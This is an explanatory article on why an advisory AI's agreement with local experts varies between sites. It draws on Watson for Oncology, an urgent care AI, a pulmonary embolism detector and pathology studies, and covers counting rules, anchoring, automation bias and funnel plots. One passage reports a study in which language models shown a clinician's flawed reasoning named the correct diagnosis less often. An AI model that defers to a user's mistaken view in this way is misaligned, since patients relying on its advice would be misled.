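# Why an advisory AI agrees with local experts more at some sites than at others, and how to tell

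## What an agreement rate measures, and four reasons it can differ between sites

An advisory AI recommends a decision that a human is free to reject. Examples include a points-based risk score that a judge consults before setting bail and a language model that suggests a diagnosis. A common way to evaluate such a system is to report its agreement rate, the share of cases in which its advice matches what local experts decided. Medical papers usually call this concordance. The rate can vary widely between sites, meaning the hospitals, courts, countries or review teams that use the AI, and gaps of the same size can have quite different causes.

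IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked treatment options for individual cancer patients, agreed with local doctors far more often at one hospital than at another. Fierce Biotech reported that Watson agreed with the tumour board (the panel of specialists who settle a patient's treatment) on 96% of lung cancer cases at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bangalore, India. At Gachon University Gil Medical Centre in Incheon, South Korea, it agreed with the doctors on 49% of stomach cancer cases. According to R&D World, these figures covered 112 patients in Bangalore and 185 in Incheon.

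The Indian and Korean figures differ in disease as well as in place, so they don't show that Watson suited India and not Korea. HealthExec's *Cancer AI tops 92% agreement with multidisciplinary tumor board* reports agreement above 92% on lung cancer at a Korean hospital, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Thai figure of 78% for stomach cancer. Place therefore seems to have mattered little for lung cancer and a good deal for stomach cancer, and the contrast between India and Korea mixes the effects of place and disease. Such a contrast is not unusual, since a systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found rates from 23.2% to 95.83% across 26 studies of Watson.

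### The two-by-two table

When a decision is yes or no, such as whether a patient has a condition that needs treatment, each case falls into one of four cells, according to what the AI advised and what the expert decided. The numbers below come from *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), published by the FDA, the US medical device regulator. The guidance uses them to compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. Here the AI replaces the new test, and the local expert replaces the old one.

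| | Expert: yes | Expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: yes | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| AI: no | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 220 |

The agreement rate is (40 + 171) / 220, or 95.9%. The remaining nine cases are disagreements. A disagreement counts as an override only if the expert saw the advice and departed from it, and evaluators do not always know whether the expert saw it. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic where physicians saw the AI's recommendations only if they scrolled down. The AI's advice and the physician's decision differed in 199 visits, but nobody knows how many of those were overrides.

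A single rate also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests each agree with the comparison on 552 of 572 cases, or 96.5%. One test misses 19 of the comparison's positives and adds one extra, while the other misses one and adds 19. These would be very different faults in an AI that advises on emergency referrals, because the first would mostly miss referrals that the local experts would make and the second would mostly recommend referrals that they wouldn't.

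Most real advice isn't a simple yes or no, so evaluators have to decide what counts as a match. Watson sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For Consideration" and "Not Recommended". *Use of a cognitive computing system* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) counted a case at Gachon as concordant if the board's choice fell into either of the first two groups. The matching rule can affect the agreement rate as much as the choice of hospital does. One lung cancer adviser listed in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* agreed with the recorded treatment in 57% of cases when only exact matches counted, and in 79% when partial matches also counted.

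The table doesn't show who was right. Judging that requires a reference standard, which is whatever evaluators take as the correct answer, such as a biopsy, a later outcome, an expert panel or a guideline. In the FDA's example, 51 of the 220 patients have the condition according to the reference standard, so the base rate (the share of cases that are truly positive) is 23.2%. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the AI or the expert calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that either calls negative. The AI correctly identifies 44 of the 51 positive cases and 168 of the 169 negative cases, so its sensitivity is 86.3% and its specificity is 99.4%. The expert's sensitivity is 78.4% and specificity is 97.6%.

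Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on skill and partly on the threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a judge says yes. Suppose two doctors both put a patient's chance of cancer at 30%. One orders a biopsy when the chance is above 20%, and the other only when it is above 40%. The case will fall in a disagreement cell even though their estimates match.

### Four explanations for a gap

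Most people first think of model failure, where the AI gives bad advice more often at one site than at another. In the urgent care study, for instance, the AI missed a history of congestive heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and became breathless when lying down. If errors like this explain a low agreement rate, the local experts' answers will match a reference standard in most disagreements, and the disagreements will tend to involve a particular kind of case or input that the AI handles badly.

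Distribution shift is a difference between the cases at a site and the cases the developers used to build the model. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) cites a Chinese study reporting that lung tumours in China differ markedly from Western ones in their mutations of a particular gene. If a difference in cases causes the gap in agreement between sites, the gap should shrink when one compares similar patients, such as those with early-stage disease at each site.

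Sometimes the AI and the experts assess the same patient equally well, but there is still good reason for their choices to differ. This is legitimate practice variation, which law, resources, evidence or patients' values can justify. Shin and colleagues traced the low agreement rate for stomach cancer at Gachon to two such differences. Korean national health insurance did not cover one drug combination that Watson favoured, and Korean doctors routinely used another that American doctors did not. In the data, legitimate variation appears as a few substitutions that recur in the same direction. The local experts agree among themselves, and a written rule, price list or guideline accounts for the pattern. An unjustified local habit would look much the same, so the pattern alone does not prove that the variation is legitimate.

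The last reason is evaluator bias, a distortion that comes from how the experts judged the cases, how they saw the advice, or how somebody recorded the result. IBM reported that Watson matched 73% of the Manipal tumour board's original breast cancer decisions, and 90% after the board reviewed the same cases again. The patients were the same both times, and only the judging had changed. IBM took the rise as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science, which may be right. But a rate suggests evaluator bias when it changes with the procedure, such as whether the experts see the advice or how strictly answers must match, while the cases stay the same.

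More than one of these reasons can apply at the same site. The 49% at Gachon reflects insurance rules and prescribing habits, and the gap between it and Manipal's 96% also reflects a different disease. Distribution shift and model failure are especially easy to confuse, because a shift in the cases may or may not make the model fail. Gachon's colon cancer results show how a rate could fall without any new failure. Watson agreed with the board on 85% of the 250 patients who were having treatment after surgery and on 40% of the 90 whose cancer had spread, or 73% overall. If the sizes of the two groups were swapped, the overall rate would drop to about 52%, even though Watson and the board would make the same recommendations for each kind of patient as before. By contrast, if a clinic used a model built on adults' records for children, the new cases could well lead to wrong advice, and the model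 would need to be fixed.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

The FDA's example also shows that reviewing only the disagreements can miss most of an AI's errors. In seven of the 211 cases where the AI and the expert agreed, both were wrong. They missed the condition in six patients and raised a false alarm in one. Someone who reviewed just the nine disagreements would have found one error by the AI and eight by the expert. They would have concluded correctly that the AI was more accurate, but missed seven of its eight errors.

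Agreement can even rise while accuracy falls, if one side influences the other. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published hospital cases, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. After the models saw an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which model and clinician had at least three candidate diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. When the clinician's list instead left out the correct diagnosis, the models named it less often than when working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some of the newer models were barely affected. A site where doctors type in their own opinion before asking for advice may therefore have a high agreement rate largely because the model follows that opinion, whether or not it is correct.

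The agreement rate also falls when a correct AI disagrees with a mistaken expert. In the urgent care study, advice and decision matched in only 56.8% of visits, under a strict rule that required the same diagnosis group, drug regimen, type of laboratory test and referral. The physicians who reviewed the visits rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They gave both the same failing grade, either inadequate or potentially harmful, in about 5%. These ratings may be biased, because the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study and employed the reviewers. But even if we discount the AI's lead, 56.8% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the AI gave poor advice.

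### Concordance as evidence

Tupasela and Di Nucci, who observed a trial of Watson at a Copenhagen hospital, concluded that concordance in general is weak evidence of quality. When Watson and the oncologists agree, both may have picked the treatment with the best survival, and the match only confirms what the doctors already knew. Both may also have picked a worse treatment, in which case the match gives the doctors a false sense of security and the developers take it as proof that the program works. When they disagree, either side may have the better treatment, but the agreement rate is equally low whichever it is. Distinguishing the good possibilities from the bad would require data on what happened to the patients, which an agreement rate doesn't include.

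Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that Watson's advice drew on the judgement of doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who could enter their own recommendations even where the evidence was thin. A high agreement rate in Bangalore therefore partly measured how much the doctors there thought like the doctors in New York.

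The case for measuring agreement is mostly practical. Survival data take years to collect, whereas an agreement study needs only case records and the AI's output. Often there is no alternative, and the FDA recommends reporting agreement when no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* also compares the program to a colleague's second opinion, which is useful whether it confirms the doctor's plan or prompts the doctor to reconsider. A study at Manipal gives this some support. In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues found that the board changed 136 of 1,000 decisions after seeing Watson's advice. The study recorded the board's reasons for the changes, but not whether the patients did better.

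These are good reasons to compute the rate, but they do not make it a measure of quality. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, notes that high agreement is meaningful only if the comparator is already known to perform acceptably. How informative an agreement rate is therefore depends on what one knows about the local experts, including how often they agree with each other. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) accordingly scores models against the disagreement among physicians.

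Companies and regulators still use agreement as evidence. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. Doctronic had shown the state's regulators internal data in which the AI's treatment plan matched the physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, IT Brief UK reported. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The AI also reached the clinician's diagnosis in only four out of five cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so in roughly a fifth of cases the two agreed on the treatment but not on the diagnosis. The American College of Physicians urged Utah's medical licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness. When the state published five months of results, TechTarget covered them under the headline *Physicians mostly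 agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### The order of the checks

Someone with a table of agreement rates by site should first check how each site recorded agreement and whether its experts had seen the advice, because a fault there spoils every later calculation. The next check is whether chance and base rates explain the gap, since they can make two sites' rates differ even when the AI and the experts are equally skilled at both. If the gap is too large for that, the comparison should be limited to similar cases. Finding out which side is wrong takes a reference standard and many hours of expert time, so it is worth doing only if the gap persists among similar cases. Some disagreements will remain with neither side plainly mistaken, and those should be checked against local standards, which include the law, insurance rules, guidelines and the threshold at which people act.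 The decision whether to retrain the AI, adapt it, restrict it or leave it alone comes last.

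## Checking how each site recorded agreement and whether the AI influenced the experts

Two sites' agreement rates are comparable only if both sites counted agreement the same way. Often they did not, because each hospital or court ran its own study under its own rules. A reader comparing sites needs to know which of the AI's outputs counted as a match, which cases the evaluators left out, which version of the model they ran, what information they gave it, and whether they compared its advice with one expert's decision or a panel's.

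### Four rates from one study

The Manipal breast cancer study, which reported the rise from 73% to 90% mentioned earlier, shows how much these rules matter. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board. Different rules produce four different agreement rates for the same patients.

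| Watson's output that counts as a match | Board decision used | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended" only | Original | 46% |
| "Recommended" or "For Consideration" | Original | 73% |
| "Recommended" or "For Consideration" | Disagreements judged again in 2016 (conference, 2016) | 90% |
| "Recommended" or "For Consideration" | Disagreements judged again in 2016 (journal, 2018) | 93% |

The lowest of these rates appears in *Journal Review*, a critique Coiera (2018) posted on a health informatics blog. Watson had marked the board's original choice "Recommended" in only 46% of cases, and the other 27 percentage points of agreement came from treatments marked "For Consideration". Matching any treatment on a list is easier than matching a single one, and Coiera could not tell from the paper how long the lists were. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the board's choice appeared,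 which would distinguish a site where Watson offered two alternatives from one where it offered ten.

Other advisers are at least as sensitive to the counting rule. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports that a second, probability-based version of the lung cancer adviser described earlier agreed with the recorded treatment in 27% of cases when only exact matches counted, and in 76% when partial matches counted too. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine Watson studies in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* and counted "For Consideration" as agreement. A hospital that counts only "Recommended" would compare poorly with their average even if its doctors and its copy of Watson were no different from anyone else's.

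The Manipal study also left out four types of breast cancer (colloid, adenocystic, tubular and secretory) because IBM had not trained Watson to treat them. Excluding them is reasonable for testing Watson on the cases it was built for, but it raises the agreement rate. Suppose these types made up 5% of another hospital's breast cancers and that hospital included them. If Watson matched the doctors on none of them and on 73% of the rest, the hospital would report 69% agreement.

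At Manipal, two senior oncology fellows read each record, picked out the facts that Watson needed and typed them in. Coiera objected that nobody had tested whether the two fellows would enter the same case in the same way, and that they may have done the harder part of the work. A hospital that relies on clerks or automatic extraction could get a lower agreement rate from the same model.

Doctors may know relevant facts about a patient that the AI has no field to record. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* gives the example of a patient who wanted to avoid hair loss and nausea because her daughter was getting married the following month. A doctor who knows this may well choose a different drug from an AI that does not, and the table will show a disagreement although neither made a mistake. IBM partly explained the low agreement on metastatic cancer at Manipal this way, and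 wrote that the care team had overridden Watson's advice. But the board made its original decisions before Watson gave any advice on these cases, so those decisions cannot have been overrides.

Evaluators should also record the model's version and the date it ran. Suppliers update their products, so two sites that use an AI of the same name a year apart may be testing different systems. The dates can also differ between the experts and the AI. In the Manipal study, the board made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave all of its advice in 2016.

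### The second review at Manipal

Because treatments and guidelines had changed in the meantime, Somashekhar and colleagues had the board do a blinded second review of the cases on which it had disagreed with Watson. This review produced both the 90% that The Hospitalist reported from the December 2016 conference and the 93% in the journal paper.

Coiera's main objection is that the board judged only the disagreements again, so the agreement rate could rise but not fall. The board would surely have changed its mind about some of the agreements too if it had judged them again. Coiera therefore set the second figure aside and relied on the 73%.

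The researchers had a good reason for a second review. If a new drug came out in 2015, a 2014 decision made without it is weak evidence of whether Watson and the board would agree today. But the same reasoning applies to the cases on which they had agreed, since those decisions were just as old.

An agreement rate of 73% means about 466 agreements and 172 disagreements. To reach 90%, about 108 of the disagreements, or 63%, had to become agreements. *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) likewise reports that the board changed its decision in 63% of the disagreements. If the board had also reviewed the 466 agreements and moved away from Watson's options in 10% of them, the final rate would have been 83%. To cancel the rise, it would have had to move away from Watson's options in 23% of them. So agreement with the board's up-to-date views was probably higher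 than 73%, but nobody can say by how much.

Watson may have influenced the second review despite the blinding. Any board member who knew that only disagreements came back would have known that Watson had advised something different from the first decision. Hagen adds that Manipal's hospitals had been using Watson for six months by the time of the conference, so some members may already have known what it tended to recommend. Either kind of knowledge would have pushed the second decisions towards Watson.

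The early reports can also mislead. ecancer gave agreement as 90% overall, nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. The overall rate can't be higher than both subgroup rates. The two lower figures come from the board's original decisions, for which The Hospitalist gives 79% of 514 patients and 46% of 124, or 73% overall. Checking whether the subgroup rates in a table average to the total takes a minute, and if they don't, somebody has probably mixed two procedures.

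### One expert or a panel

Watson tends to agree more with panels than with individual doctors. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) pooled nine breast cancer studies with 4,427 patients and found average agreement of 90.7% with tumour boards and 59.9% with individual clinicians. The review suggests that panels combine several kinds of expertise and so stay closer to the evidence and guidelines Watson relies on.

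That may be so, but the 31-point gap exaggerates the difference. The panel average includes Manipal's 93%, which came from the second review. With the original 73%, the panel average falls to 82%. One Chinese study, with 55% agreement, supplies more than two thirds of the patients treated by individual doctors, and without it the average for individual doctors rises to 71%. These two changes reduce the gap to about 11 points. Even that may partly reflect geography, because the remaining studies of individual doctors are all from Thailand, while the panels were in China and India. Still, a table that lists one hospital's panel beside another hospital's individual doctors is likely to make the AI look better at the first hospital.

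### How the experts' decisions become biased

Even if every site follows the same rules, the AI may influence the experts' decisions. The best-known problem is anchoring, in which people who see a suggestion before they decide tend to start from it and adjust too little. Anchoring raises agreement whether or not the advice is right.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives an idea of how much the AI can influence experts. Oncologists at a cancer centre in New Jersey chose treatments for breast cancer patients, then saw Watson's options and chose again. Oncologists who specialised in other cancers picked a treatment that Watson rated as acceptable in 75.5% of cases before seeing its advice and 95.3% afterwards. The rate for breast cancer specialists barely changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%. Both groups made a choice before seeing the advice, so the influence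 could be greater where the advice comes first.

The specialists also agreed with Watson more than the generalists did before the doctors saw its advice, and less afterwards. A table that mixes sites where experts saw the advice with sites where they didn't can therefore rank the sites in the wrong order. The paper describes the generalists' change as an improvement, and it may have been one, since their later choices were closer to the specialists' choices. But its main measure of improvement was closeness to Watson's options, which would have risen just as much if the doctors had followed bad advice.

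Experts may also come to defer to an AI more over time, checking its advice less carefully after months in which it has usually been right. Researchers call this automation bias. The agreement rate then rises even though the AI and the patients stay the same. A site in its third year will look better than one in its third month, so it is fairer to compare them using data from the same number of months after launch.

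Alerts that nobody reads have the opposite effect. If the experts never open the advice, agreement stays at the level they would have reached alone, and the site will show less agreement than one where experts read the advice and follow it. Its disagreements are not rejections of the AI. Similarly, a bail decision that differs from the risk score may not be a rejection of it, because the judge may never have read the score.

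Unanswered alerts cause a related problem. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, studied alerts that told hospital doctors which patients were at high risk of dying. The doctors could agree or disagree with each alert, and they disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 they answered. That figure excludes any alerts they didn't answer. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 alerts, and its doctors answer 600 and agree with 84% of those. The true agreement rate would be about 90% if they agreed with all the unanswered alerts, and about 50% if they disagreed with all of them. Sites with low response rates can't be ranked by agreement without some idea of why doctors didn't answer.

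When reviewers know they are being compared with an AI, the effect on agreement is harder to predict. A doctor who expects scrutiny may follow the guidelines more closely than usual, which would raise agreement with an AI built on those guidelines. Another may see the AI as a rival and look for reasons to disagree. Evaluators can at least note whether a site's decisions come from routine work or from a study that the experts knew about.

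Finally, graders sometimes helped write the standard the AI relies on, or trained with the people who did, which should raise agreement. One of the three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where doctors trained Watson. She chose Watson's "Recommended" treatment in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. With only three doctors, that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.1). A shared background also doesn't guarantee agreement. Hagen mentions two earlier tests of Watson against Memorial Sloan Kettering's own oncologists, which found 90% and 50% agreement. In other fields, graders may know too little, as when a content moderator doesn't speak the dialect of a post. Agreement then depends on whether the AI makes the same mistakes.

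### Learning or automation bias: the pulmonary embolism study

The best evidence on how agreement changes with use comes from radiology. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot on a chest scan, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and shows an orange alert. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight care sites of an American health system, which introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers had both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 of the scans.

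The radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. These figures give each radiologist equal weight. Giving each scan equal weight changes them to 83.7% and 98.2%. Overall, the radiologists agreed with the AI on 96.7% of scans, mainly because it flagged only about one scan in nine and they seldom found a clot in the others.

The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. If the AI flags 11% of scans and the radiologists disagree with about 2% of its negative results, this drop raises overall agreement only from about 95% to 97%. Anyone looking for signs of influence should therefore calculate agreement separately for positive and negative advice.

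Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall. The radiologists may have learned from what happened to flagged patients that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. They add that a hospital's worries about missed diagnoses and liability could push radiologists to accept flags in either case.

The follow-up scans partly test whether learning explains the fall. If it does, many of the flags that radiologists rejected should have been real clots. Within 30 days, 1,375 patients came back for another scan, but very few of them had started with a rejected flag (26, judging by the paper's percentages and test statistics). On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 65.4% of this group (17 people) had no clot and 30.8% (8 people) had one. Most of the rejections thus look justified, which suggests that accepting such flags later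 would often have been a mistake. But nearly a third may have been missed clots, so the radiologists also had something to learn.

This evidence is weak even apart from the small numbers. Patients who return for a second scan within a month are probably sicker or more puzzling than those who don't. A new clot can form between the scans, and treatment can dissolve an old one. Even when the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36.1% of patients. That also weakens any conclusion from the patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot. In 54% of them, neither the AI nor the radiologist found one on the second scan, which could mean a false alarm or a successful treatment. The radiologists also had the AI's help on the second scan, so it isn't an independent check. Most importantly, the researchers did not divide these results by year,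 so one can't tell whether the flags that radiologists began to accept were correct.

Radiologists who accept more flags should diagnose more clots, whether they accept them because they have learned or because they have stopped checking. The AI flagged 11% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would add almost two diagnoses per hundred scans. Yet the share of scans with a diagnosis was 10.1% before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards, and the monthly figures show no discernible change. Part of the fall in rejections may therefore have another cause, perhaps that the AI came to flag fewer doubtful scans, although the paper describes its core functions as consistent throughout.

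The set of sites in the averages also changed. The three largest sites started in August and September 2019, and the other five started between July 2020 and July 2022. The yearly figures count time from the first launch and give each site equal weight, so the year-two average includes sites that were not in the year-one average. If radiologists at the new sites accepted flags more readily from the start, the average would fall even if no one changed their behaviour.

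The paper plots disagreement over time for seven of the eight sites but doesn't give an agreement rate for any of them. Its figures for each site's size and staffing suggest that such rates would need careful interpretation. At the largest site, 252 radiologists read 47,175 scans over the whole period, while at another, 19 radiologists read 10,305. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, and others rejected almost none. At a site with 19 radiologists, two or three sceptics who read a lot of scans could noticeably lower the agreement rate and make it look as if the site had a problem with the AI. Breaking the rate down by radiologist would quickly show this.

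### Why more engagement does not mean more agreement

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alert to see the suspicious part of the scan. They divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure. The group that looked least, at 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of the AI's flags. Agreement rose to 88% in the group that looked at 18% of alerts and 91% in the group that looked at 26%, then fell back to 81% in the group that looked most, at 45%.

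The researchers suggest that the lowest group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the highest group checked the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, two sites could have the same agreement rate for opposite reasons. One would need to persuade staff to look at the advice, while the other would need to address the AI's false alarms. The cause could also run the other way, because a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at it. And with fewer than 40 people in each group, other differences between the groups could have produced the pattern.

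The timing of the alerts makes it even harder to tell how much the AI influenced the radiologists. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. Some will have already formed an opinion by then, but the final report doesn't show which ones.

### Stable averages and unstable judgements

Average agreement can also stay the same while individual judgements change. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) used breast cancer images in which five pathologists had marked cell nuclei twice, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. Olayinka compared the pathologists' answers (nucleus or no nucleus) with those of a separate AI at 1,144 points on the images. The pathologists agreed with this AI 54.7% of the time in both conditions, but the equal rates don't show that they gave the same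 answers both times or that the suggestions made no difference.

They had not. In 5,188 instances a pathologist judged the same point in both conditions:

| | Agreed with the AI with suggestions | Disagreed with the AI with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI without suggestions | 2,326 | 503 |
| Disagreed with the AI without suggestions | 515 | 1,844 |

The pathologists switched in 1,018 instances, or 19.6%. Of these switches, 515 went towards the AI and 503 away from it, so they almost cancelled out.

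Some or all of the switches may have happened without the suggestions. People often answer differently when they see the same image again, and nobody measured how often these pathologists would have done so unassisted. The unassisted readings always came first, so practice and memory may have affected the later ones. The suggestions came from a different algorithm than the AI in the comparison, so the results can't show whether people defer to the AI they are using. The images came from only five patients, and Olayinka's estimates of agreement ranged from about 50% to 65% when one patient at a time was left out.

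The table also shows how Manipal's procedure can raise the measured agreement rate when overall agreement has barely changed. On the first reading, the pathologists agreed with the AI in 54.5% of these instances. If the evaluators had asked for a second reading only where the two disagreed, 515 disagreements would have become agreements and the rate would have risen to 64.5%. When the pathologists reread every instance, the rate was 54.8%. The bias Coiera objected to can therefore add ten percentage points. It probably does not account for the whole rise at Manipal, where 63% of the disagreements became agreements, compared with 22% here. However, choosing among cancer treatments is also a very different task from spotting nuclei.

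### How to separate influence from judgement

The most direct method is to record the expert's decision before showing the advice, as the New Jersey study did, and again afterwards. The first decision shows how far the AI and the expert agree independently, and any change shows how far the advice moves the expert. Evaluators need to count changes in both directions, since the average may hide them. This method takes extra work, and it can understate the advice's influence in ordinary use because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Some sites may already have the records they need. If a hospital keeps radiologists' draft reports with the time of each draft, evaluators can compare a draft written before the alert with the final report.

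In silent running, the AI gives advice on live cases but nobody at the site sees it. The site can then measure agreement on its own patients, under normal working conditions, without the AI influencing the doctors. This also avoids Manipal's problem of comparing old decisions with new advice. A few months of silent running at each of the eight radiology sites would have shown how often the radiologists agreed with the AI before it could affect them. Hospitals need to decide in advance what to do if the silent AI finds something urgent that the doctor has missed, because a rule that lets someone step in also changes the decisions under study. Silent running can't show how people will react to the advice once they see it.

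Evaluators can measure the AI's influence on the experts by having the system show or hide its advice at random in each case, then comparing agreement when the advice was visible with agreement when it was hidden. Suppose one hospital has 90% agreement with the advice visible and 78% with it hidden, and another has 79% and 77%. A table of ordinary agreement rates would show a gap of 11 points between them. When the experts judge alone, the gap is only one point, so almost all of it comes from how readily staff at the first hospital follow the advice. That may be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is right. Experts who see the advice in half of their cases may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half, which makes the influence look smaller than it is. Randomising by expert instead of by case reduces this problem but requires more experts.

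Repeat readings, in which an expert judges the same case again after enough time to forget it, measure how consistent the expert is. Olayinka's data cannot show whether the AI's suggestions cause experts to change their judgments. To find that out, evaluators would have to assign cases to experts at random and guard against order and memory effects. They should also include some repeat readings without the AI, to measure how often experts change their judgments anyway.

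An expert's consistency also limits how high the AI's agreement rate can go. If an expert gives their usual answer to each case 90% of the time, two of their readings of the same case will match 82% of the time. An AI that always gave the expert's usual answer would agree with any one reading 90% of the time, so an AI that scores 88% at such a site has almost no room to improve. Olayinka's pathologists repeated their own answers 80% of the time, which puts the limit between 80% and 89%. The AI agreed with them 55% of the time, so their inconsistency can explain only part of the disagreement.

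## Testing whether the sites differ by more than chance and base rates

Even if every site counts agreement the same way and hides the advice from its experts, the rates will differ by chance because each comes from a limited number of cases. Suppose a clinic tests an AI on 31 cases and the advice matches the expert's decision in 10 of them, or 32%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than the usual textbook formula, gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 50% for the long-run agreement rate.

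Watson agreed with local experts on 96% of 112 patients at Manipal (95% confidence interval 91% to 98%) and 49% of 185 patients at Gachon (42% to 56%). Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But it could explain the gap between two of the colorectal cancer studies in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, which found that Watson agreed with tumour boards on 87% of 69 patients and 91% of 250. The standard error of the difference between two rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), or 4.4 percentage points for these studies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from 13 points higher in the larger study to 5 points higher in the smaller one.

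Calculating this interval is better than checking whether the two sites' separate intervals overlap, because those intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically clear. Small differences also take a lot of data to detect. Evaluators need nearly 700 cases at each site for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 85% and 90% agreement. Only five of the 31 studies in the review had that many.

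### Funnel plots

With many sites, a funnel plot is the simplest check. Each site is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its agreement rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target, usually the overall rate, and curved lines on either side mark how far a site of each size could stray by chance. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain the method for hospital death rates, and it works the same way for agreement. If the target is p and a site has n cases, the limits are p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. A target of 85% gives these limits:

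| Cases at the site | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.1% to 94.9% | 69.4% to 100% |
| 100 | 78.0% to 92.0% | 74.0% to 96.0% |
| 400 | 81.5% to 88.5% | 79.5% to 90.5% |
| 1,600 | 83.3% to 86.7% | 82.2% to 87.8% |

Among 40 identical sites, about two will fall outside the 95% limits by chance, so auditors usually reserve serious action for sites outside the 99.8% limits.

A ranking of the same sites shows none of this. If 20 sites each had 50 cases and a true agreement rate of 85%, the top site would typically show about 94% and the bottom one about 76%. The following year, other sites would probably take those places. *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis* reports the same criticism of charts that list sites in order of their results. Rankings also tend to put small sites at both ends, because their rates vary most.

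A site inside the limits may still differ from the others. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Even in the years when a unit's death rate fell within the 95% limits, the units differed by more than chance, and some had relatively high death rates year after year. Agreement rates could behave the same way. A site with 79% agreement on 100 cases is inside the limits in the table, but four such years in a row would give it 79% on 400 cases, which is outside even the 99.8% limits.

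Sometimes a large share of the sites fall outside the funnel, as with four studies of Watson in lung cancer from the review above. Together, the studies found agreement in 83.3% of 1,029 patients.

| Watson compared with | Patients | Agreement | Standard errors from 83.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment actually given | 149 | 65.8% | −5.7 |
| Physicians' decisions | 165 | 73.3% | −3.4 |
| Tumour board | 310 | 85.2% | +0.9 |
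| Tumour board | 405 | 92.4% | +4.9 |

Three of the four are outside the 99.8% limits, so the idea of a single true rate with some noise around it must be wrong. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and they often deal with it by widening the limits until most sites fit. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends that only as a last resort, after a search for whatever the analysis has left out. That seems right here. Both of the higher rates come from comparisons with tumour boards, and wider limits would only make that pattern harder to notice. (With four studies, of course, the pattern may be a coincidence.)

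### A model with sites and experts

A funnel plot treats a site's cases as independent, although one expert may have judged hundreds of them. A multilevel logistic model allows for this by giving each site and each expert a separate term:

log-odds of agreement = β₀ + βx + u + v

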